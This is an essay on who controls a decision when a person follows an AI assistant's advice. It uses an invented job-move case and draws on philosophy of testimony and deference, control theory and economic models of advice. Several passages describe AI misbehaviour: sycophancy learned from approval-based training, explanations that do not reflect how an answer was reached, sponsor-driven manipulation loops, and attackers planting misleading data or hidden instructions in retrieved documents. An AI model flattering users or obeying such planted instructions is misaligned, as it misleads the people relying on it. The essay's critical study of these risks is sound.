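# Who controls whom when people rely on AI for information

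## What it means to rely on an AI for information

Many people now ask AI chatbots the questions they once took to a search engine or a friend. These chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from a huge amount of text to produce fluent answers to almost any request. People ask for facts, such as whether a drug is safe with alcohol, for opinions on what would be fair or wise, and for plans that they then carry out. An adviser is any person or system that supplies information or recommendations that someone else acts on. When a person does what an AI adviser recommends, it is not obvious who made the decision.

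In an invented example, a firm in another city offers Mara a job that pays more than her present one. Her father, who is getting frail, lives ten minutes from her flat. She has until Friday to reply. On Tuesday she types all this into an AI assistant and asks whether she should go. She reads in the answer that rents in the new city are about a fifth higher, that the firm is growing, that her career ought to come first at her stage of life, and that she should accept. The answer ends with an offer to draft the acceptance letter. Mara finds the answer convincing, has the assistant write the letter, reads it once and sends it.

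Nobody forced Mara, and if asked, she would say that she made the decision herself. She may be right, but the details of the case so far aren't enough to tell.

### Believing on another's word

Mara believes the rent figure on another's word. She hasn't looked at any listings and can't check the reasons for the figure herself, at least not by Friday. Philosophers call this condition epistemic dependence. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) is the classic account. It begins with a list of things Hardwig believes without having the evidence: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding, and that nuclear power plants are not safe enough. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

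Suppose that person A has evidence for some proposition p and person B has none. B may still have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p, for instance because B knows that A has made the necessary inquiry. Hardwig points out that this kind of reason is odd because it concerns A and does not strengthen the case for p. A chain of such appeals must end with a person who holds the evidence. Hardwig grants that whether a reliable expert's word is itself evidence for p depends on what "evidence" means, but says that most of his argument needs only the weaker claim that B's reasons depend on A's.

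B may lack the training to repeat A's inquiry, to judge its quality, or even to understand it. Hardwig thinks B's belief can still be rational. Otherwise, most beliefs in a complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational the more their society knew. Experts also depend on others in this way. Hardwig describes a particle physics article with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a given number in it was obtained.

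Hardwig then concludes, more contentiously, that since the layman's judgment is worse than the expert's, the layman ought not to make up his own mind on matters where there is expert opinion. He can raise an objection, but the expert must judge whether it is any good. He can check one expert by asking others, but this only extends his reliance on experts. Hardwig allows that a layman may rationally refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to laymen than to peers, because only a peer can test a biased colleague's argument. Where the best experts disagree, Hardwig says the layman should suspend belief if he can.

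Taking the rents on another's word doesn't in itself show that Mara has lost control of anything, unless the same is true of the physicists. Hardwig's account does require her to have good reasons to think the adviser has good reasons, and it is less clear how an AI system can meet this requirement than how a doctor can. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) apply Hardwig's account to AI and note that some scholars deny that AI systems have justified beliefs at all. They hold that a system can be a proper source of knowledge if it reliably tracks the truth, whatever its internal workings. They ask for demonstrated competence in the subject, claims laid out so that people can check and overturn them, and conduct such as truthfulness and candour about the limits of what the system knows.

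These are all demands on developers, and Mara can verify very little from her phone about whether they are met. If she asks the assistant how it reached its conclusion, she may get what Marchal and colleagues describe as a plausible-sounding explanation for an output that was already fixed. Hardwig's other remedy, consulting a second expert, is also weaker than it looks, since two chatbots that learned from overlapping data may agree because they share a mistake.

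### Reliance, trust, deference and delegation

In ordinary speech these four words run together, but Mara could do any one of them without some of the others.

*Reliance* on something requires only that a person's plans will go wrong if it fails, as when people rely on bridges and bus timetables. *Trust* adds an expectation about the adviser, roughly that it is truthful and knows the limits of its competence. *Believing on Trust* (Kappel 2014) proposes a way in which the kind of trust in Hardwig's cases can ground justified belief and knowledge. But people can also rely on a source without trusting it. A reporter may rely on a press officer she doesn't trust, provided she knows which way his statements lean and corrects for it.

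*Deference* means adopting a judgment because it is the adviser's. If Mara had sent the same letter because she weighed the assistant's arguments against her own and found them better, she would not have deferred. *Delegation* means handing over all or part of a decision, with or without the power to take it back. Mara could delegate without deferring by letting the assistant pick a removal firm, while thinking she would pick a better one herself if she had a free afternoon. She could also defer without delegating by signing everything herself but never asking whether the advice was good. She would then keep what economists call formal authority, the right to decide, but might not have real authority, which is effective control over the decision.

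It also matters what she hands over: a question of fact (the rents), a value judgment (that her career ought to come before her father), or an action (writing and sending the letter). Hardwig meant his defence of deference to cover questions of fact, not value judgments. He restricts his paper to propositions for which there is evidence, and in a footnote he refers to moral reasoning as a dialogue among presumed equals. Perhaps there are moral experts, and perhaps an AI system could be one, but that would take a separate argument. Handing over the action may be the most harmless of the three if she has already made the decision herself, because she is then using the software as a tool to carry it out.

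Real answers mix these together. "The firm is growing" is a factual claim, but placing it ahead of anything about her father suggests what should count. A person who thinks she is collecting facts may also take in a ranking of her priorities. Researchers have begun to study how often people hand over each of these things, using records of real conversations.

### The control loop

Engineers have terms for who or what determines an outcome, and they fit Mara's case well. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of an engineering textbook, introduces them with a household thermostat. Someone chooses a temperature, the *setpoint*, say 65°F. A *sensor* measures the room's temperature. A *controller* compares the measurement with the setpoint and computes a signal. An *actuator*, here the furnace, responds to the signal by heating the house. The controller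 shuts the furnace off when the room rises a little above 65°F and turns it on again when the room falls a little below, and the loop repeats.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) extend this picture to people and institutions. They describe a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, but argue that running such a loop is not enough to be in control. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A thermostat doesn't meet this definition, because the householder chose its goal of 65°F.

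Mara would say that on Tuesday evening the goals were hers, the assistant was a sensor that reported on rents and prospects, and she was the controller. The worry is that the assistant was the controller and she was the actuator. It took in her description of her situation, computed what was to be done and put out a signal, which she carried out. An actuator does necessary work, as a furnace does in heating a house, but the controller's signal determines what it does.

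Both descriptions fit everything an onlooker could have seen that evening. They differ over what would have happened if the answer had been "stay". If Mara would have stayed just as readily, whatever reasons came with the advice, the second description is close to the truth. Many cases fall between the two. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a profile of seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees. They include having goals, assigning value to the options, planning, learning from results, and doing all this without outside control. A motion-sensitive light switch, which gives a fixed response to a stimulus, has hardly any of these capacities. Mara has them all, but she may have used very few of them on this decision.

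Mara can lose control in a second way, while still making the decisions herself. The textbook's other example is the cruise control of a car. On a level road the car's speed *y* is ten times the throttle setting *u*, and the controller sets *u* = 10(*r* − *m*), where *r* is the speed the driver chose and *m* is the speedometer reading. The textbook assumes an exact speedometer, so *m* equals *y* and *y* = 100*r*/101, and a driver who chooses 65 mph gets about 64.4. If the speedometer instead reads 10 mph too low, then *m* = *y* − 10, which gives *y* = 100(*r* + 10)/101, or about 74.3 mph, while the dial reads 64.3. The driver's goal hasn't changed and the controller's arithmetic is correct, but the car is going about nine miles an hour faster than the driver chose. In the same way, Mara could weigh everything carefully by her own standards and still reach the conclusion that a slanted set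 of facts favors. Thinking harder for herself would help if her problem were deference, but it does little to correct slanted facts, so she needs a second source to check them against.

Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, gives the user another place in the loop. He imagines glasses that overlay computer-generated sights and sounds on the street. A paying sponsor's aim is the setpoint, a generative AI system is the controller, cameras and microphones are the sensors, and the user is the house. The system tries to influence the user, detects the reaction, adjusts its tactics and tries again. In one scene, a simulated couple at the next café table chat about their new car, and turn to the engine when the listener seems interested in it. Rosenberg argues by analogy from invented cases, and offers no measurements of how well such a loop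 would work on people. Whether the user is more like the house or the furnace depends on the sponsor's aim. Mara is like the house if the sponsor wants her to feel well disposed towards a brand, but like the furnace if the sponsor wants her to help fill a vacancy by Friday.

### Approval as a training signal

An assistant can mislead people even without a sponsor, because of how developers train it. After a model has learned from text, developers commonly have people compare pairs of its answers and mark the one they prefer. They use many such comparisons to fit a second model that predicts how much people will like an answer, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. This makes chatbots much more helpful and polite. But the people comparing answers, like Hardwig's layman, often can't check what they read, and they may prefer an answer that sounds confident or agrees with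 them. If they do, training will reward agreement along with accuracy, and sometimes in place of it.

A developer who wants good answers but measures users' approval may get a system that is very good at winning approval. The result is *sycophancy*, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Pearson tells a story in a footnote, for another purpose, that illustrates the problem. A new worker at a nitroglycerin factory had orders to keep a thermometer reading below 300 degrees. His supervisor found the batch dangerously hot and the worker holding the thermometer under the cold tap. The worker had lowered the reading without cooling the batch, much as an AI system can win approval without giving accurate answers.

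### Who shapes the answer

"The assistant" is a convenient name for the source of Mara's advice, but several parties had a chance to shape what she read.

The developer, the company that trained the model, chose the training data and the instructions for the people who compared answers. The operator, the company that built a product on that model, can add standing instructions that users usually don't see. If Mara's assistant came with a job-search app, its operator might earn a fee for each vacancy filled. Hardwig thought that kind of stake could justify refusing to defer, but Mara would first have to know about it. An advertiser may also pay for a mention of a neighbourhood or a removal firm. Rosenberg wants regulators to consider requiring AI spokespeople to announce promotional content and name the sponsor.

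The people who write an assistant's sources also influence its answers. Many assistants search the web before they answer, so the figure for rents may come from a letting agent's page. Marchal and colleagues describe attackers who plant misleading data in the collections that AI systems consult, or hide instructions in a document so that the model follows them when it retrieves the text. Increasingly, another AI system may have written the source, and then even the developer may find it hard to tell where a claim began.

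The last party is Mara herself. She wrote three paragraphs about the job and one sentence about her father. A sycophantic system would infer which way she was leaning from that message, and perhaps from her earlier conversations if it stores them, and recommend that choice. She would then be acting on her own first inclination rather than an outside party's goal, but she might have dropped that inclination by Friday if the system had not repeated it as though it were a second opinion.

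## Philosophical arguments on whether a person who defers is still an agent

Suppose Mara would have sent whichever letter the assistant recommended. It is then tempting to say that she had no more part in the decision than a furnace has in choosing the temperature of a house. Spelled out, the actuator argument runs like this:

1. On some range of questions, a person does whatever the adviser's message recommends, and would have done so if it had recommended something else.
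2. On those questions, then, the message fixes what she does, and her own goals and judgment add nothing.
3. An agent is someone whose own goals and judgment determine what she does.
4. So on those questions she is not an agent but an actuator.

Whether Mara is an actuator depends largely on what she would have done if the assistant had given her bad advice. If she has followed its advice a hundred times out of a hundred, she may be an actuator, but she may equally be a careful person who checked each answer and found it good. We can't tell which she is from a record that contains no bad advice.

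How much control Mara gives up also depends on which options she was already prepared to consider, since she would not have burned down her office because a chatbot recommended it. She gives up very little by following its advice on which of two removal firms to hire, but a good deal by following its advice on whether to leave her father or stay near him.

Even if the assistant's message fixes what Mara does, she can still contribute to the act, because the recommendation depends partly on what she typed. If she had written that she could not bear to live far from her father, she would probably have received different advice. Her goals can therefore shape the advice, and so affect what she does even if she follows it exactly.

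### What the person still contributes

A taxi passenger who asks for the station chooses none of the turns, but nobody would call her an actuator, because she decided where the car was going. Mara might likewise reply that she sets the goal and the assistant only works out how to reach it. But an adviser can shape the goal as well. Mara never said what she wanted from the next ten years. She asked whether she should go, and the answer included a goal, that her career ought to come first at her stage of life. If she adopted this goal along with the recommendation, she can't point to it as her own contribution.

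Everyone picks up goals from parents, friends and books, so it would be too strict to require that a person's goals have no outside source. Philosophers disagree about which influences of this kind amount to manipulation. A fairer requirement is that she can compare a new goal with the other things she cares about, and drop it if they matter more to her.

Mara also chose the source. Someone who compares the records of ten fund managers and gives one of them her savings has used her judgment once, in advance, on many decisions. But choosing this way requires evidence, and *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) points to a tension between using evidence to identify authorities and believing them on their authority. The difficulty is worse if the adviser supplies the evidence of its own reliability. Most of Mara's grounds for trusting the assistant are earlier answers that sounded right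 to her. She has tested a few, including baking advice and a spreadsheet formula, and they worked. Those tests give her some reason to trust the assistant, but they are poor evidence that it can advise her on whether to leave a frail parent.

Finally, Mara could say that she would stop following the assistant if it let her down. If that is true, she would not act on just any message, and the actuator argument no longer applies to her. But to stop, she has to find out that something is wrong. Suppose she checks rents by asking the assistant, reads the news in its summaries, and has it condense her sister's long emails. She then relies on the assistant for access to every other source, so she would learn of its failures only through it. She may be ready to stop but never find a reason to. Even without this filtering, advice about a job move is hard to judge, since she will never see how the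 year would have gone if she had stayed.

These replies describe what an adviser could do, and a person who occasionally consults one independent source avoids much of the danger. How much she should check depends on how good the adviser is. Some philosophers think that with a good enough adviser, she should set her own reasons aside altogether.

### Preemption

Joseph Raz developed this idea for practical and political authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Two people who take a quarrel to an arbitrator expect him to weigh the reasons on both sides. Once he has ruled, they don't weigh his ruling against those same reasons, because that would count the reasons twice and defeat the purpose of going to him. Raz calls this replacement of the reasons by the ruling preemption. He holds that an authority earns such treatment if following it helps people do what they already have reason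 to do better than working things out for themselves would.

Linda Zagzebski extended the idea from action to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). According to Hauswald's *Epistemic Deference* (2018), she holds that an authority's belief gives a layperson a reason to believe the same thing, and that this reason replaces the layperson's other reasons rather than adding to them. Zagzebski bases this on the layperson's own conscientious judgment that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by trying to work the matter out herself. On this view, a person who defers on that basis is still governing herself. The theory develops the reply about choosing the source, and it faces the same difficulty if the layperson's judgment rests on evidence that the adviser supplied.

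Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks whether the thesis applies to AI systems. He treats authority as relative to a person and a domain, so a system might be an authority for a nurse about X-rays but for nobody about the weather. Under "AI preemptionism", a user should replace her own reasons with the system's output where it has authority. The main argument for this, which Lange finds in Raz and Zagzebski, is the track-record argument that if the authority is right more often than the user, mixing in her own opinion lowers her accuracy.

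In an invented example, a layperson and an adviser answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. The adviser gets 90 right and the layperson 70, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree on about 34 questions, and the adviser is right on 27 of those and the layperson on 7. If the layperson always follows the adviser, she scores 90. If she keeps her own answer in half the disagreements, chosen at random, she loses 13.5 right answers and gains 3.5 on average, which brings her average score to 80.

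Lange adds that AI systems don't tire and that they work without social or economic pressures. The claim about pressures may be true of a hospital's image classifier, but it is hard to accept for a chatbot in a job-search app whose operator earns a fee for every vacancy filled.

### Lange's objections and his alternative

Lange nonetheless rejects AI preemptionism, because he thinks familiar objections to deferring to human authorities become more serious when the authority is a machine. One objection is that an authority can overlook something the layperson knows. She might suspect this of a human expert, but an AI system's general success may lead her to assume that it has already taken her reasons into account, and so to defer uncritically. Another objection is that people can become entrenched in a bad community of belief. An AI system can make this harder to notice because it helps determine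 what they see.

Deferring to an opaque system is worse, because a doctor who drops her own reading of a scan in favour of an unexplained verdict gives up her reasons and gets none in return. Human experts also show their weaknesses, for instance by hesitating or contradicting themselves, and Lange thinks that AI systems lack such visible signs. *Learning from AI's Bullshit* (Landes, 2025) cites research which found that models had become more likely to answer questions they get wrong.

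Some of this fits image classifiers better than chatbots. A chatbot gives reasons and often expresses doubt. But its explanation may be a plausible account of an output that was already fixed, as Marchal and colleagues warned, and its doubt may be just part of its writing style. Mara's difficulty is therefore a little different from the doctor's. She has plenty of reasons but cannot tell which of them, if any, influenced the recommendation.

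In place of preemption Lange proposes a "total evidence" view, on which an AI output is one reason among the others a person has. She should withhold or reconsider her deference in any of four cases:

- the question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
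- she has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, she defers.

That last step brings the view closer to preemption than its name suggests. In an ordinary case, where none of the four conditions holds, Lange's user does what a preemptionist would do. A defender of preemption could even accept all four conditions as grounds for denying that the system has authority on the question. The practical difference is that Lange's user has to keep her own reasons in mind to notice when a condition applies. Hauswald reaches a similar position on human experts in his earlier paper. He argues that deference itself involves several tasks and an active, critical stance, which he takes to conflict with Zagzebski's thesis.

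In the invented example, whether the layperson benefits from keeping her own reasons depends on how well she can tell when to override the adviser. Suppose that in 10 of the 34 disagreements she knows something relevant that the adviser was never told, and that she is right in 6 of those 10. If she overrides the adviser only in those 10, she scores 92, which is better than either of them alone. If she is right in only 3 of the 10, the same policy gives her a score of 86.

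Lange thinks his view protects human expertise, since a doctor who must watch for exceptions stays in practice. It may do so less than he hopes, because a doctor who meets an exception once a month defers on all the other days and misses the practice that would have kept up her skill at noticing one. Lange himself calls the account demanding and says few current systems would easily qualify as authorities under it. The nearest candidates are narrow medical imaging systems that have gone through rigorous clinical validation.

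### Whether an AI system can be an authority

All of this assumes that an AI system can be an epistemic authority. On the standard view, an authority knows or understands more than the novice does, and knowledge requires belief, which language models arguably don't have. Yet people rely on chatbots much as novices rely on experts. Rico Hauswald addresses this problem in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025). According to Mizrahi's *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025), Hauswald considers denying that the models are authorities, granting that they have beliefs, or changing the definition. Hauswald chooses the last, and proposes that deferring to a model means treating its outputs as indicators of truth strong enough for the user to adopt the belief they point to.

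Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that this would make far too many things authorities. A tree's rings are an excellent indicator of its age, so the tree would be an authority on how old it is. Mizrahi instead objects that if language models can't take responsibility for their outputs, they do not merit the respect that people give to authorities.

*Experts or Authorities?* (2024), by Andrea Ferrario, Alberto Termine and Alessandro Facchini, argues that AI systems are not genuine experts, however accurate their predictions, because they lack the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise involves. *New Publication*, a notice from the University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, summarises the paper as allowing AI only a weak authority in certain contexts. But the paper also holds that a person who successfully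 appropriates an AI system forms a hybrid with it that can be both an expert and an authority.

Who decides may depend less on the label than on the form of the output. A forester who counts tree rings depends entirely on the tree for its age, but he still decides whether to fell it, because the count doesn't include an instruction and he has to bring his own goals to it. Mara would have been in his position if she had asked only for the rents. Instead, she asked what to do and read that she should accept, which left nothing for her to decide based on her own goals. The idea of the hybrid expert applies to her only if what she did with the assistant counts as appropriation, and reading a letter once and sending it hardly does.

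### Words that nobody asserts

People who rely on a human adviser usually rely on testimony, a claim that someone makes and stands behind. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay by a writer who goes by TsviBT, argues that text from a large language model (LLM) does not qualify. Someone who testifies stakes some reputation on the claim. Her listeners can question her further, watch her change her mind, and keep track of how often she is right. They can also trace a claim to its origin. If Carol calls Alice a liar and Bob calls her a cheat, but both got it from Eve, there is only one witness against Alice. Listeners can't check a language model's sentence in these ways, the essay argues, because it is "said by no one, to no one, for no reason".

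Sparrow et al. (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that if nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does, nobody can hold it to account for the worth of its outputs. They conclude that such outputs justify belief or action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. If the company behind Mara's assistant disclaims responsibility for career advice, only Mara is left to accept that responsibility. She would then be answerable for a decision even if her own judgment had little influence on it.

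A reader of TsviBT's essay replied by imagining two posts. One contains a 2,000-digit number that refutes the Collatz conjecture, an unproved claim that repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding one, always leads to 1. The other is a collection of first-person accounts of human rights abuses by Vietnam veterans. If a language model turned out to have written both, the number would be as valuable as before, because anyone could verify it, but the accounts would be worthless.

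The claims in Mara's answer fall at different points between these two. She could check the rents against the listings in an evening, so it matters little that nobody asserted them. But nobody asserted "your career ought to come first at your stage of life" either, and it sounds like advice from someone who has watched many careers unfold.

Philosophers who accept that model text isn't testimony still need a way to decide when to rely on it. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, proposes a separate concept for it. Bell thinks new concepts don't resolve the hard questions, and prefers to reason about an AI system as if it were a human witness, except where the differences matter to the question. A layperson choosing between two human experts looks at their track records, their interests and whether others agree with them. These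 things bear on whether a source is likely to be right, and Bell sees no reason why an AI system's lack of intentions should make them irrelevant. This seems a good answer on matters of fact, but it leaves Mara with nobody to question or blame.

### Dependence that enlarges agency

The actuator argument treats dependence as a loss, but Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* gives a reason to think it is often a gain. Most philosophers, following Annette Baier, hold that people can rely on objects but can trust only other agents, since only an agent can betray. Nguyen points out that climbers speak of trusting a rope, and that people feel something like betrayal when the ground gives way. A walker in a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground but tests every step, while on a pavement she doesn't think about it. In Nguyen's sense, she trusts the ground when she relies on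 it and has stopped questioning whether it is reliable. This differs from the kind of trust that involves expecting an adviser to be truthful, and a person can have one without the other.

Nguyen argues that people need this unquestioning attitude because they have too little time and attention to question everything. It also makes outside things part of a person's agency. Someone who trusts her online calendar goes to the appointments it lists without checking them, much as she acts on her own memory. She can keep more appointments than someone who double-checks every entry, and it would be odd to say that the calendar controls her life.

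In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that a person's mind can include objects outside the body. Their character Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. To get to the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, while Inga, who has a healthy memory, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook plays the same role for Otto as memory does for Inga, so he believed the address was correct even before he looked it up. They require that the notebook be a constant in his life, that it be easy to consult, and that he automatically endorse what it contains. They also suggest that he should have consciously endorsed the contents previously. If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, then he isn't under outside control when he follows it.

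Mara's assistant has a weaker claim to be part of her mind than Otto's notebook has to be part of his. Like the notebook, the assistant is always with her, and she accepts what she reads there without much thought. But Otto wrote the notebook's entries himself, and they stay as he wrote them. Mara has never endorsed most of what the assistant will produce next week, and its developer can change the model overnight without her noticing. An assistant that only stored her own notes would have a much better claim.

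On Nguyen's account, when Mara trusts a source she also gives up looking for its failures. The reply that she would stop relying on it if it failed depends on her noticing those failures. Nguyen does say that such trust is a disposition, which a person can suspend for a moment without losing it. Climbers who have trusted a rope for years still inspect it for wear. The danger for Mara is greatest if she trusts the assistant and has no practice of checking it. Making the assistant part of herself would not relieve her of blame either. *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* (2025) argues that researchers who outsource intellectual work to AI enhancements remain just as responsible for mistakes in the final product, although they may sometimes share that responsibility with the designers.

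### Why moral deference seems worse

Suppose Mara had all the facts and asked only whether it would be wrong to leave a frail parent for a better job. Many people who would take the rents on trust would be uneasy about taking this answer the same way. Sarah McGrath, in *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), asks why. By "pure" she means that the person doesn't rely on the adviser for any non-moral information. If there are moral facts and some people know them better than others, deferring about them ought to be as ordinary as deferring about chemistry.

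McGrath discusses one explanation for this puzzle, which is that moral advice can't be checked independently. Anyone can compare a forecaster's record with the weather, but judging a moral adviser's record requires moral opinions, and a person who trusted her own would not have needed the adviser. The track-record argument for preemption is therefore hard even to begin on moral questions, because people disagree about how often an adviser has been right. Developers who train a model on people's approval have the same problem, since approval shows only what the raters think is right.

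In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills emphasizes moral understanding instead. In her example, a reliable friend tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it. Hills is willing to suppose that Eleanor knows it is wrong. But Eleanor doesn't understand why, so she can't explain it to anyone or work out what it implies for a similar case. If she gives up meat, she does the right thing without responding to the reasons that make it right. With rents, Mara loses nothing important if she has the correct figure but no idea how anyone arrived at it. If Hills is right, a correct verdict about Mara's father would still leave Mara without the understanding she needed for herself.

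A serious objection to Hills's argument is that if Mara has good reason to doubt her own judgment and a mistake would wrong her father, insisting on working it out herself looks a little self-indulgent, since he would presumably prefer that she got it right. Hills's argument is more persuasive as advice about what to ask for. Mara could ask the assistant what she might be overlooking, then try to see for herself whether each point matters. She would still be depending on the assistant, but she would come away with reasons she could use again.

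### Control at different levels

Chin and colleagues define being in control as setting goals and achieving them. Under this definition, whether a person followed advice does not settle whether she was in control. They give the example of a farmer who has power over his fields and a fine harvest but goes hungry because he can't cook. Someone who follows good advice and gets what she wants therefore has more control than someone who rejects all advice and never gets what she wants.

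They also think control comes at different levels. Lower-level goals serve higher-level ones, and a person can lose control at a lower level without losing it higher up. The taxi passenger doesn't control the turns but fully controls the destination. So the actuator argument can be true of one thing a person does without being true of her life as a whole. Sharma and colleagues, who studied real conversations with an AI assistant, likewise hold that deference is not in itself disempowering.

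A person can also lose control without anyone else gaining it. Chin and colleagues list ways a person's sensing can fail, such as distortion or information that comes too late, and ways she can become unable to change a goal she already has. Any of these could happen to Mara even if neither the assistant nor anyone behind it was trying to control her.

The definition is most vulnerable to the actuator argument when an adviser influences a person's goals. If an adviser talks Mara into a goal and then helps her achieve it, she still seems to have set a goal and achieved it. Chin and colleagues also require that she be able to reset her goals. This helps, provided that the ability is real and she doesn't depend on the same adviser to tell her when to use it.

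### Asking what would have changed the decision

Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, offers a way to examine a single decision by separating two uses of language in delegation. Cybernetic language coordinates action: "pass the salt" succeeds when the salt arrives. Epistemic language coordinates understanding, and succeeds when the words match the facts and the hearer can check that they do. Both are legitimate. Lumbroso is concerned about text that looks like an explanation but actually functions to win approval. For example, "You look good today" might be a report or flattery, and the hearer can't tell which from the sentence alone.

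Lumbroso therefore proposes that every consequential choice come with a condition, testable by a third party, under which it would have been different. Suppose a coding agent reconciles two versions of a file and reports that it kept the newer one. A supervisor can approve this without understanding the reason for it. If the report adds that the older version still referred to a component that no longer exists, the supervisor can check this and would know to expect the opposite choice if the component were still there. An agent can invent such a condition, but the supervisor may discover this by testing it, which is impossible if the report gives no condition.

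The support for this proposal is modest. Lumbroso describes three episodes from his own work with AI systems and presents them as illustrations, not controlled evidence. He also cites a study of felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges' discretionary decisions about defendants with identical risk scores differed by race. Nobody had required the judges to give reasons that an outsider could assess, so the pattern became visible only when researchers looked at the cases in aggregate. Those judges were certainly not actuators of the risk score, but a person can override an adviser and still have no reasons for the decision that would survive inspection.

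Lumbroso writes about people who supervise AI agents, but the same question applies to a person who has followed an AI system's advice. Suppose Mara's sister asks her on Wednesday what would have made her stay. If Mara can only say that the answer was convincing, it is hard to find anything in the decision that came from her. Under Lange's rule, Mara should also have held back, because nobody has validated the assistant on whether people should leave their parents, and she knew a good deal about her father that she never told it.

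Mara might instead say that she would have stayed if the rents had been 50 percent higher, or if her father had fallen again. In that case she relied on the assistant for a figure, and perhaps for the wording of a letter, but made the decision herself. Her sister can test this by looking up the rents. If they turn out to be that much higher, her sister can see whether Mara contacts the firm. And if their father falls on Thursday and Mara doesn't even reconsider, then her decision did not depend on the condition she gave.

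## Formal models of advice and who determines the outcome

Economists have built mathematical models of advice in which one party knows more, the other has the right to decide, and their interests differ. The models leave out much of what makes Mara's situation hard to judge, but economists can use them to calculate how far an adviser determines the outcome and how much the person who acts on the advice loses as a result.

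### The right to decide and control over the decision

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, describe a principal, such as a company's board, and an agent, such as its managers. The principal has formal authority, the right to decide which project the company will carry out. There are at least three projects, which look alike until someone investigates, and at least one would be very bad. The principal has probability *E* of learning what every project is worth, and the agent has probability *e*. Each probability depends on that party's effort.

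If the principal is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If she isn't, she does better to approve whatever an informed agent proposes than to pick at random and risk a disastrous project, as long as the agent's favourite project benefits her on average. Aghion and Tirole say the agent has real authority when she approves his proposals like this.

Suppose Mara has a 20 percent chance of working out by Friday which option is best for her, and her adviser has a 90 percent chance. She decides on her own knowledge 20 percent of the time and approves the adviser's proposal 72 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.9). In the remaining 8 percent, neither of them knows, and she does nothing. She always has the right to overrule the adviser, but in most cases it is rational for her not to use it. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgent deadlines among the things that move real authority to the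 better-informed party. Mara has a deadline, and anyone who consults an assistant on twenty matters a day is probably overloaded.

A principal may accept this loss of control because it encourages the agent to investigate. If the agent gains *b* when his favourite project goes ahead, an extra unit of *e* is worth (1 − *E*)*b* to him, so he works less hard the more often the principal can overrule him. This benefit hardly applies to software. A chatbot will research a question just as thoroughly for a user who checks everything, so Mara gets no extra effort from it by checking less.

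Aghion and Tirole also ask whether the agent will pass on information that would help the principal investigate. Suppose he gets only a fraction β of his full benefit *b* when she picks her own favourite. He then gets β*b* if she becomes informed, and an expected *eb* if she stays ignorant, because he gets his way with probability *e*. He therefore gains from helping her only if β is greater than *e*. An adviser with a 90 percent chance of knowing the answer, who would get 60 percent of his benefit from her favourite, does better to withhold the information. The operator of a job-search app may be in this position if a link to reviews by former employees would cost it a fee.

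Formal authority is still worth something if the agent can prove what he knows. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case where one of the serious projects would lose the principal money. She doesn't know which one, but she can refuse to approve any project until the agent shows that his proposal isn't the losing one. Mara couldn't visit her father if she worked weekends, so she could likewise refuse to accept the job until she has seen a draft contract without weekend shifts. This works only with evidence she can verify, which doesn't include a chatbot's assurance that the firm respects weekends.

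### What a biased adviser can credibly say

In Aghion and Tirole's model, each party learns either everything or nothing, whereas most advice is partly informative. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) works out how much a biased adviser can convey. Economists call this setting "cheap talk" because the adviser can send any message without penalty and the listener can't verify it. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), from an MIT course, goes through a simple version of their model, which also fits the following example.

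Suppose Mara has taken the job and asks a letting agent how much rent to pay. The right figure for her is between £1,000 and £2,000 a month, and she considers every figure in that range equally likely. The agent knows the right figure but would like her to pay £50 more because he earns a commission. Mara knows about this bias. On a scale from 0 (£1,000) to 1 (£2,000), the right figure is θ, the amount she pays is *a*, and the agent's bias *b* is 1/20. Her loss is (*a* − θ)², so an error twice as large is four times as bad. The agent's loss is (*a* − θ − *b*)².

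If Mara took the agent's figure at face value, he would add £50. If she expected this and subtracted £50, he would add £100. So she can't rely on any exact figure from him. She can rely on a rough statement, such as "near the bottom of your range". The agent could exaggerate only by moving up to the next rough statement, which might make her pay more than even he would like. Crawford and Sobel prove that in equilibrium, where neither party can gain by changing strategy alone, the adviser always divides the range into intervals and reveals only which interval the truth lies in.

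At a boundary between two intervals, the agent must be equally happy with either message, which makes each interval 4*b, or 0.2, longer than the one below it. With three intervals, the lengths are 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, which add up to 1. With four, the extra lengths alone would total 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, more than the whole range, so at most three distinct messages are credible. Mara responds to each message by paying the midpoint of its interval, which is £1,067, £1,300 or £1,733. At the first boundary, where the right figure is £1,133, the agent would like her to pay £1,183, which is about £117 from each of the two nearest midpoints.

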